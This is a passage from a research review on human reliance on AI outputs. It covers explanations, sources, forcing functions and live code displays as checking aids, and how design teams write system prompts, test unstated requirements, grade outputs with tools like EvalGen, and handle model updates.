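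Everyone who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the LSAT questions it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. Even without explanations, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, unlike the average human-AI pair in the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues.

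The overall averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have made them wary of it.

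The way the researchers prepared the LSAT explanations suggests why a good argument may be of little use. They condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. Participants saw a plausible case for whichever answer the AI recommended, so plausibility was little help in judging whether the answer was right.

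The researchers also tried adding a counter-argument whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Someone who doubts an answer still has to find the right one. Participants still liked this aid. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version with highlights chosen by one of the researchers said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

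### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may skip it and accept the answer. A simple version of this account is that a check is worth making when

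*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from accepting it, and *c* is the effort of checking. The same comparison decides whether an agent's specification is worth reviewing. People don't have to do this calculation to behave roughly this way, and they may misjudge any of the four quantities.

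Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people in total, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its proposed path on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Drawing the path reduced overreliance on large mazes but made no clear difference on small and medium ones, where people could find the exit fairly easily themselves. The table gives the size of this effect and two others on large mazes. Larger numbers mean a greater reduction in overreliance, but they are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points.

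| Change | Reduction in overreliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| Drawing the path instead of only naming the exit | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawing the path instead of describing it in words | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Paying $0.50 for each correct maze instead of $0.01 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The written path, a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right", was no better than having no explanation. It contained the same information as the drawing, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves, so the effort of checking seems to matter as well as the content. The reward also seems to matter, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a right one was larger. In another experiment, which measured how people traded pay against effort, they valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

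In an analysis that Vasconcelos and colleagues hadn't planned in advance, the drawn path also raised overall accuracy on large mazes. So it doesn't seem to have reduced overreliance simply by making people suspicious of everything.

These results don't really contradict the LSAT results. Checking the maze path was quicker than solving the maze, and no valid path could lead to a wrong exit. LSAT arguments took effort to assess, and an argument for a wrong answer could sound as good as one for the right answer. A designer who wants an explanation to help with checking should therefore ask whether the explanation would be visibly worse if the answer were wrong.

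One version made mistakes even more visible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions, but that is a very small group. The aid is also of limited use, because software that can detect a path crossing a wall could reject the suggestion itself. People are needed mainly to catch mistakes that software can't recognise.

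### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied these effects with answers from language models. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

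| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. On these questions, the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible, so this result is weak evidence of how people treat answers in general. Comparisons between the rows are more useful.

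Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with one.

Sources on their own came closest to what a checking aid should do, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers. The increase in accepting right answers is less certain, because they reported no significant effect of sources on those answers.

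When an answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%. Based on the percentages in the table, people would still get more answers right with both than with sources alone if the system were right more than about 57% of the time, although they would catch fewer of its mistakes. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate system, which the experiment didn't test.

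Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer more often, but still only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't open any and 20% when they had none. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question, at 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. They may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

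Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. This did little harm here because the sources were real and mostly accurate. But links to invented or irrelevant pages could make a wrong answer look better without giving users any way to correct it. Even sound citations don't mean that the system answered the right question, as Wen, Dong and colleagues showed in their tests of research agents.

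Contradictions within an explanation helped some people reject wrong answers. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the Brazil question, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of this kind. People accepted 70% of these wrong answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

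The contradictions happened to occur in the answers to three questions rather than being assigned at random, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most people still accepted the answer, even though the contradiction was in a short paragraph and took no special knowledge to spot. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but they didn't test this.

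### Making people think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that pushes people to think about a problem instead of accepting the first answer they see. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them. In one, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

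The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace with one that was lower in carbohydrates but had a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong because the AI had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The table shows how well people identified that ingredient.

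| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers (a standardised difference, Cohen's *d*, of 0.66) and reduced overreliance (*d* = 0.36). The three designs didn't differ significantly. People with no AI still did much better on the same questions, so wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even with the forcing functions.

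Overall accuracy hardly changed, so if the forcing functions helped people when the AI was wrong, they must have led to some wrong answers when it was right. The averages in the table imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe forcing functions as reducing people's reliance on both correct and incorrect suggestions.

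The extra effort and delay can still be worthwhile when accepting a wrong output is worse than rejecting a right one. Someone checking a drug dose might accept them, but someone choosing a synonym probably wouldn't. A system could also reserve the delay for consequential decisions.

Users may like a system less when it has a forcing function. Participants rated the system as significantly more complex with one (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 compared with 3.78), though neither difference was significant. Participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse on the questions where it was wrong. A team that chose the design with the best ratings could easily choose one that helps users catch fewer mistakes.

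### Running the output to see what it does

If the output is a program, the user can run it instead of relying on the system's description. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a Python editor that shows a program's runtime values next to each line and updates them as the user edits. Programmers can get the same values from print statements, but they have to add them and run the code again for each suggestion they want to compare.

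Seventeen people, 15 of them students, used the editor to judge AI-written code. Eight had the live display, and nine had only a button to run the program. For each of two tasks, they got five suggestions from an AI and ten minutes to produce a solution. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

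In the letter-pair task, three people without the live display submitted code without noticing that it handled ties wrongly. One had not run the code. Another relied partly on a comment about resolving ties alphabetically, which the code did not do. All eight people with the live display found the problem. Five did so by seeing two pairs with the same count in the intermediate values, and the other three by reading the code or writing their own tests.

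In the dog task, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right, so all six failures across the two tasks were in that group. With so few people, the difference in each task could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.206 for both). These results are too weak to support Ferdowsi and colleagues' conclusion that live display prevents people from relying on AI code too much or too little.

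There is better evidence that the display makes checking easier on some tasks. In the dog task, people with the display spent about 14% of their time looking through the suggestions, compared with 30% for people without it, and reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration. There was no such reduction in the letter-pair task, perhaps because people with the display spent more of their time trying to fix the mistake once they had found it.

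The AI in this study was an OpenAI model from before 2023, so its mistakes may not resemble those of current models. The value of seeing a program run probably depends less on the model, but it does depend on the input, because a text with no tied pairs would not have exposed the mistake. TiCoder chooses test inputs on which candidate programs disagree, so it could complement a live display well. Large programs are harder to check this way, since the user may have to search many displayed values for the wrong one.

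### Fitting the check to the task

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "co-audit" for any tool-assisted check of AI-generated content by a person. The audit can show that the response is fine, that it contains a mistake, or that the user's intention was mistaken. It can also help the user complete the request. In an example that Ferdowsi and colleagues use to introduce their editor, a biologist sees two equally common letter pairs in her data and only then realises that she wants the one that comes first alphabetically.

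When users find a mistake, they also need help deciding what to do about it. If the system misunderstood the request, changing the prompt may work best. If it understood the request but carried it out badly, the user might do better to fix the output directly or do the task without AI. An aid that only marks an answer as wrong leaves the user to work this out.

Gordon and colleagues expect different tasks to need different aids. They suggest that designers consider how hard mistakes are to notice, how much harm they do, how often the user has to check, and how much the user knows, among other things. A mistake in a spreadsheet formula may not matter in a quick exploration, but could be disastrous if a company bases a major decision on the result. Checks that people make constantly should take little effort, as with a spelling checker, while a finished report can justify a longer review. The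 list is a preliminary proposal from a one-day workshop at Microsoft, but it fits the cost-benefit account well, since most of these considerations affect the effort of a check, its chance of success or the loss it could prevent.

### Using software to find the mistakes

A system can also search the output for mistakes and show the user where to look. Gordon and colleagues give the example of ChatProtect, which has a language model write several versions of a statement and tests whether they contradict each other. If they do, the statement may be a hallucination (something the model made up). The user can then inspect individual sentences to see what ChatProtect has detected or removed. This narrows the search, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The models tested by Richter and Papadakis often made the same mistake every time.

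Any such checker also has to balance catching false claims against wrongly flagging true ones. For example, a report might contain 100 claims, ten of them false. A strict checker flags eight of the false claims and nine of the true ones, while a lenient checker flags five of the false claims and two of the true ones. If the user spends two minutes on each flag and always judges it correctly, the strict checker requires 34 minutes and leaves two false claims, while the lenient one requires 14 minutes and leaves five. The extra 20 minutes needed to remove three more false claims would be well spent on a medical report but probably wasted on a list of restaurant ideas.

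A checker's false alarms can also do harm, because a user who misjudges them may wrongly change a true claim. Users may also assume that a sentence has been verified because it wasn't flagged. A fair test of a checker would therefore count not only the mistakes it finds on its own but also the errors left in the final document after people have used it, including any they introduced.

### Comparing many outputs at once

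Users sometimes have to choose between several outputs, and even two long answers can be hard to compare. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) examines interfaces that help with such comparisons. They are meant for people whose judgements developers use to train models, but an ordinary user choosing between five drafts of a letter has a similar problem.

The usual method is to show a person two outputs and ask which is better. *K* outputs make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so nine outputs make 36 pairs and 100 make 4,950. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, it had people rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives all 36 comparisons at once, but the person has to keep nine answers in mind.

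Interactive groupwise comparison lets people judge whole groups of attempts at once. It was designed for AI agents that learn to control movement in a simulation, where a person may have to compare many recorded attempts. The software groups similar attempts and arranges the groups in a circular chart. It suggests which groups to compare and marks the comparisons the person has already made. The person then picks two groups and views them side by side. One judgement can cover many pairs of attempts this way, but it will be wrong for any bad attempt the software has put in a good group.

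DxHF, a tool for comparing two written answers, uses a language model to extract the factual claims from both and displays them in two lists. Lines connect similar claims, and less relevant ones appear fainter. Someone comparing two answers about a medicine could see at once that both mention the dose but only one mentions a side effect. This helps reveal what an answer leaves out, whereas many other aids mainly draw attention to what it contains.

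The language model that extracts the claims can also drop a qualification such as "in adults", which may make two different claims look the same. DxHF lets people switch back to the original text, but that helps only if they suspect a problem. Shi, who helped to develop both tools, presents them as case studies for a general framework and gives no figures for how much they improve people's judgements.

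### Checking an output without understanding it

The study by Ferdowsi and colleagues shows how an aid can help people verify an output without helping them understand it. One participant with the live display "didn't look too closely in the actual code" for the dog task and watched the values instead. Participants saw that task as a one-off, so they only needed correct numbers for one table. In the letter-pair task, they thought the code should work on any text, and they paid more attention to how it worked. Ten of the 17 participants said they preferred short or readable suggestions.

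Both approaches were sensible. Someone who needs one set of statistics may never look at the code again, while someone who maintains a program will eventually need to change it. But when an aid makes verification faster, people have less reason to read the output, and they may understand it less if they need to change it later.

People can also misunderstand the explanations a system writes for its answers. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and talk about its answers. Nine thought its explanations described, at least in part, how it had reached the answer. Sources and step-by-step solutions to maths problems encouraged this impression. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. A student can still learn from a worked solution that doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

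Understanding the output also takes confidence. Gordon and colleagues quote Michael Hilton, who introduced a code-writing model to his software engineering class. He observed that confident students quickly accepted or rejected its suggestions, while less confident ones got stuck trying to understand code that was simply bad. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that beginners may spend a long time using comments, summaries and other aids to understand output before finding out that it is bad. For such users, it may be better to run the code first and explain it only once it works.

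None of these studies tested what people understood afterwards. A simple test would be to take the AI away and ask them to predict what the program would do with a new input, or to change the program. Someone could verify a result perfectly and still fail that test. Terry and colleagues point out that people may never fully understand some outputs of systems that outperform human experts. Users of those systems would have to rely on whatever they could still verify.

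## How do design teams set a system's purpose and test that it holds?

Design teams set a system's purpose by writing standing instructions for it, then test its outputs against a list of requirements. They can rarely finish the instructions or the tests before people start using the product. Models meet many requirements that nobody wrote down, but an update can make them stop without warning. The people who grade the outputs also revise their standards while grading.

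### Instructions for people the team never meets

Someone who asks a chatbot for a travel plan can read the answer and ask again, but a team building a travel product on the same model has to write instructions that work for every customer. Developers call these standing instructions a system prompt, and the product sends them to the model with each user's message.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a trip adviser that is instructed to give personal recommendations within the user's budget and dates, keep a friendly and casual tone, clarify ambiguous preferences, and not handle bookings. If a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, a cheerful itinerary through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai could follow every instruction without mentioning visas, and the user could arrive without the right one. A user who doesn't know they need a visa probably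 won't ask about it.

Developers usually start with a short prompt, look at some outputs and add an instruction for each fault they see. Yang and colleagues describe several kinds of requirement that this habit tends to miss. In a trip planner, for example, a visa reminder applies only to trips abroad, the model may seldom break an important ban on dangerous activities, and a developer needs a map to judge whether the suggested sights are close together. If, hypothetically, one itinerary in 200 contained a dangerous suggestion, a developer who read 20 would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one, while about 50 of 10,000 customers would get one.

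### What models do with requirements nobody states

To measure how often models fill such gaps, Yang and colleagues drew up 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected candidates from real prompts and used GPT-4o to generate others and look for faults in sample outputs. They kept the candidates that at least one of three people considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and left out the other ten. Short programs or a language model checked the outputs, and on a sample the model's judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

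The first experiment used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a reasoning model. On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt didn't state it. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The checks were less than 98% accurate, so some cases near that threshold could have been misclassified.

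The models did best with formatting, where they reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements. The figure was only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions. This is a problem for the trip adviser, because its reminders about visas and weather are conditional.

Developers also seem to include instructions for things the model would do anyway. Without instruction, the models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements that came from real prompts. Stating these requirements may still be useful, because the models' success varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when a requirement was unstated as when it was stated. An edit to one part of a prompt could therefore disrupt behaviour that the developer had not specified.

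### Why not state everything?

Design teams can put every requirement in the prompt, but models then tend to meet each one less reliably. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When they stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% on average and Llama-3.3 met 79.7%. A typical GPT-4o answer would therefore miss about three of the 19. Some requirements conflicted, such as those calling for different layouts, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3% less accurate at using analogies and examples.

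This comparison makes long prompts look worse than they are. The 98.7% measures only the one requirement in the prompt, so it doesn't show that a short prompt satisfies more of the whole list than a long one.

A second experiment is a better test, because it scored prompts on all the requirements, stated or not. It used Llama-3.3 with prompts that stated 19 requirements, and tried four automatic ways to improve the prompts. One was OpenAI's prompt optimiser, which rewrites a prompt without testing it. Another was COPRO, which tests a series of rewrites and keeps the best. Yang and colleagues made the other two. The first was a version of COPRO that checked each requirement separately. The second kept the wording and searched for the best selection of requirements to state. Nineteen requirements allow more than 500,000 selections (2¹⁹), so the search used the scores of earlier selections to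 choose the next and tried only nine.

| Average share of requirements met | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO with a check for each requirement | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Search for which requirements to state | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

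The version of COPRO with separate checks raised scores by an average of 5.8 points, and the search raised them by 3.8. Most of the search's gain came from product descriptions. Neither method improved travel advice by as much as one point, and scores for individual prompts varied by more than that. The search also shortened the prompts by more than 40% without lowering any average score, so a team can probably leave out many instructions if it tests the effect.

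Both methods maximised a simple average, which gives a visa reminder the same weight as a summary at the top, so a search could drop a safety instruction to improve the layout. A team would need to mark some requirements as compulsory before letting software choose the rest.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long prompts. But the 2026 agents in PersonaCUABench still made mistakes on many requirements that users had stated.

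### What general guidelines add

A team can take some of its requirements from published guidelines. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from companies, public articles and research into 18 rules for products that use AI.

| When the rule applies | What the design should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | Make clear what the system can do; make clear how well it can do it |
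| During use | Time its actions to suit the user's situation; show relevant information; match social norms; mitigate social biases |
| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to call up; make it easy to dismiss; make it easy to correct; disambiguate or do less when in doubt; make clear why it did what it did |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from the user's behaviour; adapt cautiously; encourage detailed feedback; show how the user's actions will affect the system; provide overall controls; announce changes |

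These rules could have prompted useful questions, such as whether the trip adviser tells users that its visa information may be out of date, and whether it asks which country issued a user's passport when it isn't sure. Someone would still have had to think of visas, because the rules describe good behaviour in general and don't mention travel.

Amershi and colleagues first tested an early set of rules on 13 products themselves. They then asked 49 people with experience in human-computer interaction to look for examples in 20 popular products, including email, navigation and voice assistants. The participants' reports yielded 313 cases where a product followed a rule, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 where the rule didn't apply. Eleven experts then compared the old and new wording of nine rules and preferred the new wording for eight.

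This is good evidence that the rules are relevant to many products and that designers can understand them. It doesn't show that products that follow the rules serve people better, because nobody measured the effects on users. Participants also applied some rules differently. One thought a navigation app couldn't be biased, while another noticed that its walking times assumed a healthy user.

General-purpose agents expose other gaps. Most products in 2019 had one job that a designer could describe, but an agent that can use a browser can do too many things to list briefly. The rule about easy correction is little help once an agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, and the overall controls don't settle when an agent needs permission to act. Amershi and colleagues deliberately left out principles about decisions made inside the model, such as Horvitz's principle of weighing the costs and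 benefits of an action, because evaluators couldn't observe those decisions in an interface. For an agent, they are among the most important decisions. Amershi and colleagues also warn that a product could follow the rules on norms and bias and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods.

### Building a prototype from examples

While a design team can specify a conventional product's function and then write it, a team working with a language model often has to try a prompt to find out what the product will do. In *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, Subramonyam, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) watched 13 groups work this way in the summer of 2023. Each group, made up of a designer, an engineer and a product manager, had about an hour to prototype a tool that would help an agency write Instagram posts for its clients. None of the 39 participants had built a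 generative AI product before.

Most groups started from an existing advertisement and worked backwards to a prompt that would produce something similar. This gave people with different jobs something concrete to discuss. These groups then changed one detail at a time to see how the model responded. One group replaced American football with tennis, and another changed the customer's age and found that the advertisement hardly reflected the change.

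Starting from examples can also narrow the design. In the first five sessions, the researchers supplied a detailed example about one beauty product, and most participants designed a tool for that product instead of a general one. After the researchers added a clothing brand, later groups designed more generally. The researchers didn't assign groups to the two conditions at random, but the change suggests that a team's first examples can set a product's purpose before anyone has agreed on it.

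The groups also wrote their own assumptions into prompts. One product manager described Tesla's audience as mainly men of about 35. A marketer who later used such a tool would see boxes for the product and the tone, but not the assumption about who buys the car. No marketers took part in the sessions, so every group filled in some of the missing expertise by asking Google's chatbot Bard how marketing works. Its answers gave them a starting point but oversimplified the process. Customers or domain experts could have corrected the groups' assumptions early.

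### Testing when the answers vary

An ordinary software test gives the program an input and checks for the one right output. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023), Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 software engineers, 14 of them at Microsoft, who were adding AI assistants to products. They found that this kind of testing did not work because the same input could produce a different answer each time.

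One engineer ran each test ten times and counted it as a pass if at least seven runs succeeded. This is sensible, but it can hide a serious decline. If each run succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of a pass is

*P* = Σ C(10, *k*) × *r*ᵏ × (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 10.

A feature that works 90% of the time passes 99% of these tests. If an update lowers that rate to 70%, the feature still passes 65% of them, so the team would probably miss the drop. The team would learn more by comparing the number of successful runs before and after an update, over many examples, than by relying on a single pass mark.

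More runs cost more money. One engineer estimated that each test cost one or two cents, so running 500 examples ten times each would cost $50 to $100 every time the team changed the prompt. Another had started automating tests but was asked to stop because of the expense. A third had to suspend tests because they slowed the live product. Teams also had no ready-made standard of good output. They kept spreadsheets of hundreds of examples, which they had to revise by hand when the prompt or model changed. One company paid outsiders to label about 10,000 responses.

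These interviews took place in 2023, when most of the engineers were new to language models. Testing tools have improved since then, but teams still have to decide what counts as good.

### Why grading changes the criteria

Language models can do some of the grading, but they make mistakes too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that uses a person's judgements to choose among automatic checks.

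1. GPT-4 reads the product's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit or a positive tone. The user edits the list.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, as computer code or as instructions to another language model.
3. While this runs, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool selects the check that agrees best with those marks, and reports how well the whole set agrees.

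The measure of agreement combines two quantities. Coverage, *c*, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, *f*, is the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake. The score is the harmonic mean of *c* and 1 − *f*:

agreement = 2*c*(1 − *f*) / (*c* + 1 − *f*).

A set of checks that rejects everything has perfect coverage but scores zero, because *f* is 1.

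Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, which chooses its criteria automatically. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, so the result shows what informed users could achieve. The two systems also selected their checks differently, which may explain part of the difference. On summaries of doctors' calls with patients, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs. Many of those bad outputs revealed personal information, so the checks are too unreliable to protect patients' privacy.

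Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen. The task was to pick up to three well-known names from each tweet and describe them, without extracting hashtags. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift and saw two forms of it.

Some participants added criteria after seeing a fault they hadn't expected, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one. The rule about hashtags proved ambiguous when an output turned "#Nike" into "Nike". A second participant thought the model shouldn't have extracted the name at all, while a third was happy as long as the "#" was gone. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which only looked for the symbol, so it matched only the third participant's wishes.

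This is why a team can't complete its specification before evaluation starts. To do so, it would have to foresee every kind of output and decide which to accept. Models produce cases nobody foresaw, and each one can require a decision that the written rule doesn't settle. A new model or prompt then produces more such cases. The two participants who graded some outputs first found it useful, but they kept refining their criteria afterwards.

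A study of nine people, each working for up to 40 minutes, can't prove that criteria never settle. Most of them were also working on somebody else's task, so they may have had fewer firm views than they would about their own product. Shankar and colleagues reply that more time might not help, because the criteria changed in response to what the model produced. They compare this with teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they see more students' work. Some requirements can still be firm from the start, such as a hospital's requirement that summaries mustn't reveal patients' names.

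Drift can also mean that people lower their standards to fit the model. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how outputs varied, they wanted to accept those in which *most* items were proper nouns. The first rule may have been too strict, or they may have got used to a fault. A team can guard against the second possibility by recording why it changed a criterion and regrading earlier outputs. It could also ask whether it would have relaxed the rule if the model could have met it.

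### When the model changes after release

A product can get worse even if its developers change nothing, because the company that supplies the model may update it. Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 versions of GPT-4o (May, August and November) and three of Llama (3, 3.1 and 3.3). Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Updates lowered performance by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases where the prompt didn't state the requirement, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

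A product may depend on many unstated requirements, so a 5.9% rate for each can create a large overall risk. If ten requirements behaved independently, the chance that at least one would fall this far in a single update would be 1 − 0.941¹⁰, or about 46%. Stating all ten in the prompt would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Yang and colleagues recommend that teams keep a list of every requirement they know about, including those they leave out of the prompt, and check all of them whenever the model or prompt changes. If an AI trip adviser stops mentioning visas, for example, the team can catch the change and add an instruction to mention them. If a language model does the checking, an update to that model could change the scores even if the product hasn't changed. Rescoring a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded would help the team tell whether the checker or the product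 had changed.

Such a list can't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of. To find one, teams need to know how people use the product, but privacy often limits what they can see. Parnin and colleagues interviewed an engineer who knew that users chose the "explain" function most often but couldn't see what they had asked it to explain. Asking users to share conversations could help, though those who agree may not be typical.

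### Whose purpose the checks protect

A provider may want to serve its users but also want something they don't. One task that Shankar and colleagues used to test EvalGen was writing product descriptions from Amazon listings and reviews. Their criteria banned negative remarks, even for products with bad reviews, because such remarks could reduce sales. This suits the seller, but a shopper would want the description to mention that a kettle leaks.

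In practice, the provider's purpose usually prevails, because the provider writes the standing instructions, chooses the checks and decides what to release. If a seller instructs a system to describe products in an entirely positive tone, for example, the shopper may never learn that the instruction exists. Testing for that tone doesn't correct this, because a description that hides a product's leak would still meet the seller's specification and pass every test.

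A provider can limit a system without working against the user. The trip adviser's refusal to handle bookings narrows the service, but a user who knows about it can book elsewhere. A provider may also have a fair reason to withhold information. Amershi and colleagues point out that if search engines fully explained their rankings, website owners could use the explanation to manipulate the rankings, which would make the results worse for everyone.

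A reasonable test of a provider's instruction is whether users would object if they could read it. Few people would mind "don't take payments", but many would mind "don't mention faults that reviewers found". If a provider would lose its users' trust by stating an instruction openly, the instruction probably serves the provider at their expense. The test has limits, since users might also object to a rule that protects somebody else, such as one against helping them track a partner. Gabriel's argument for principles that go beyond the user's wishes applies to those cases, and equally to the provider's wishes.

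The choice of graders matters too. Some practitioners who tried EvalGen wanted product managers to grade outputs, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that end users could also grade them. Shoppers and sellers would probably grade the kettle's description differently. If the team kept their grades separate instead of averaging them, it could see where the two groups disagree and where it has to choose between them.

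## Do the gaps close as models improve and users gain experience?

Better models have narrowed the gap between what people want and what they get, and training on whole conversations narrows it further. But no model can supply a decision the user hasn't made, and as people hand over bigger jobs, an unnoticed mistake can do more damage. Experience makes users more comfortable with an agent, but researchers have hardly tested whether it also makes them better at judging the agent's work.

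Terry and colleagues name two ways to narrow a gulf: improving the model and improving the interaction. Early language models weren't especially good at following instructions, and much of the improvement came from training them to do it. If all the gaps closed this way, interface designers would have little left to do. That point is still some way off, since even the late-2026 agents in PersonaCUABench lost more than a third of their score when requests came in a simulated user's own words.

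### Training for the whole conversation

Training on human feedback usually rewards a model for one reply at a time. This gives it little reason to ask a question, because a question doesn't complete any of the work. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded replies for what happened later in the conversation. To score a possible reply, they had a second language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. The score was the average, over several such continuations, of

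task success + engagement rating − length penalty.

An AI judge gave the engagement rating, and the penalty grew with the amount of text up to a fixed limit.

In one example, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote a complete function, but it also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. An alternative reply first asked about the user's preferences. A judge rated the function as more helpful than the question. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. A reward that accounted for later turns was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to a correct function.

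Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and compared it with the same model only instructed to ask questions. With simulated users, the trained model's task scores were 18.5% higher on average in relative terms, but the absolute gains were small. The code pass rate rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

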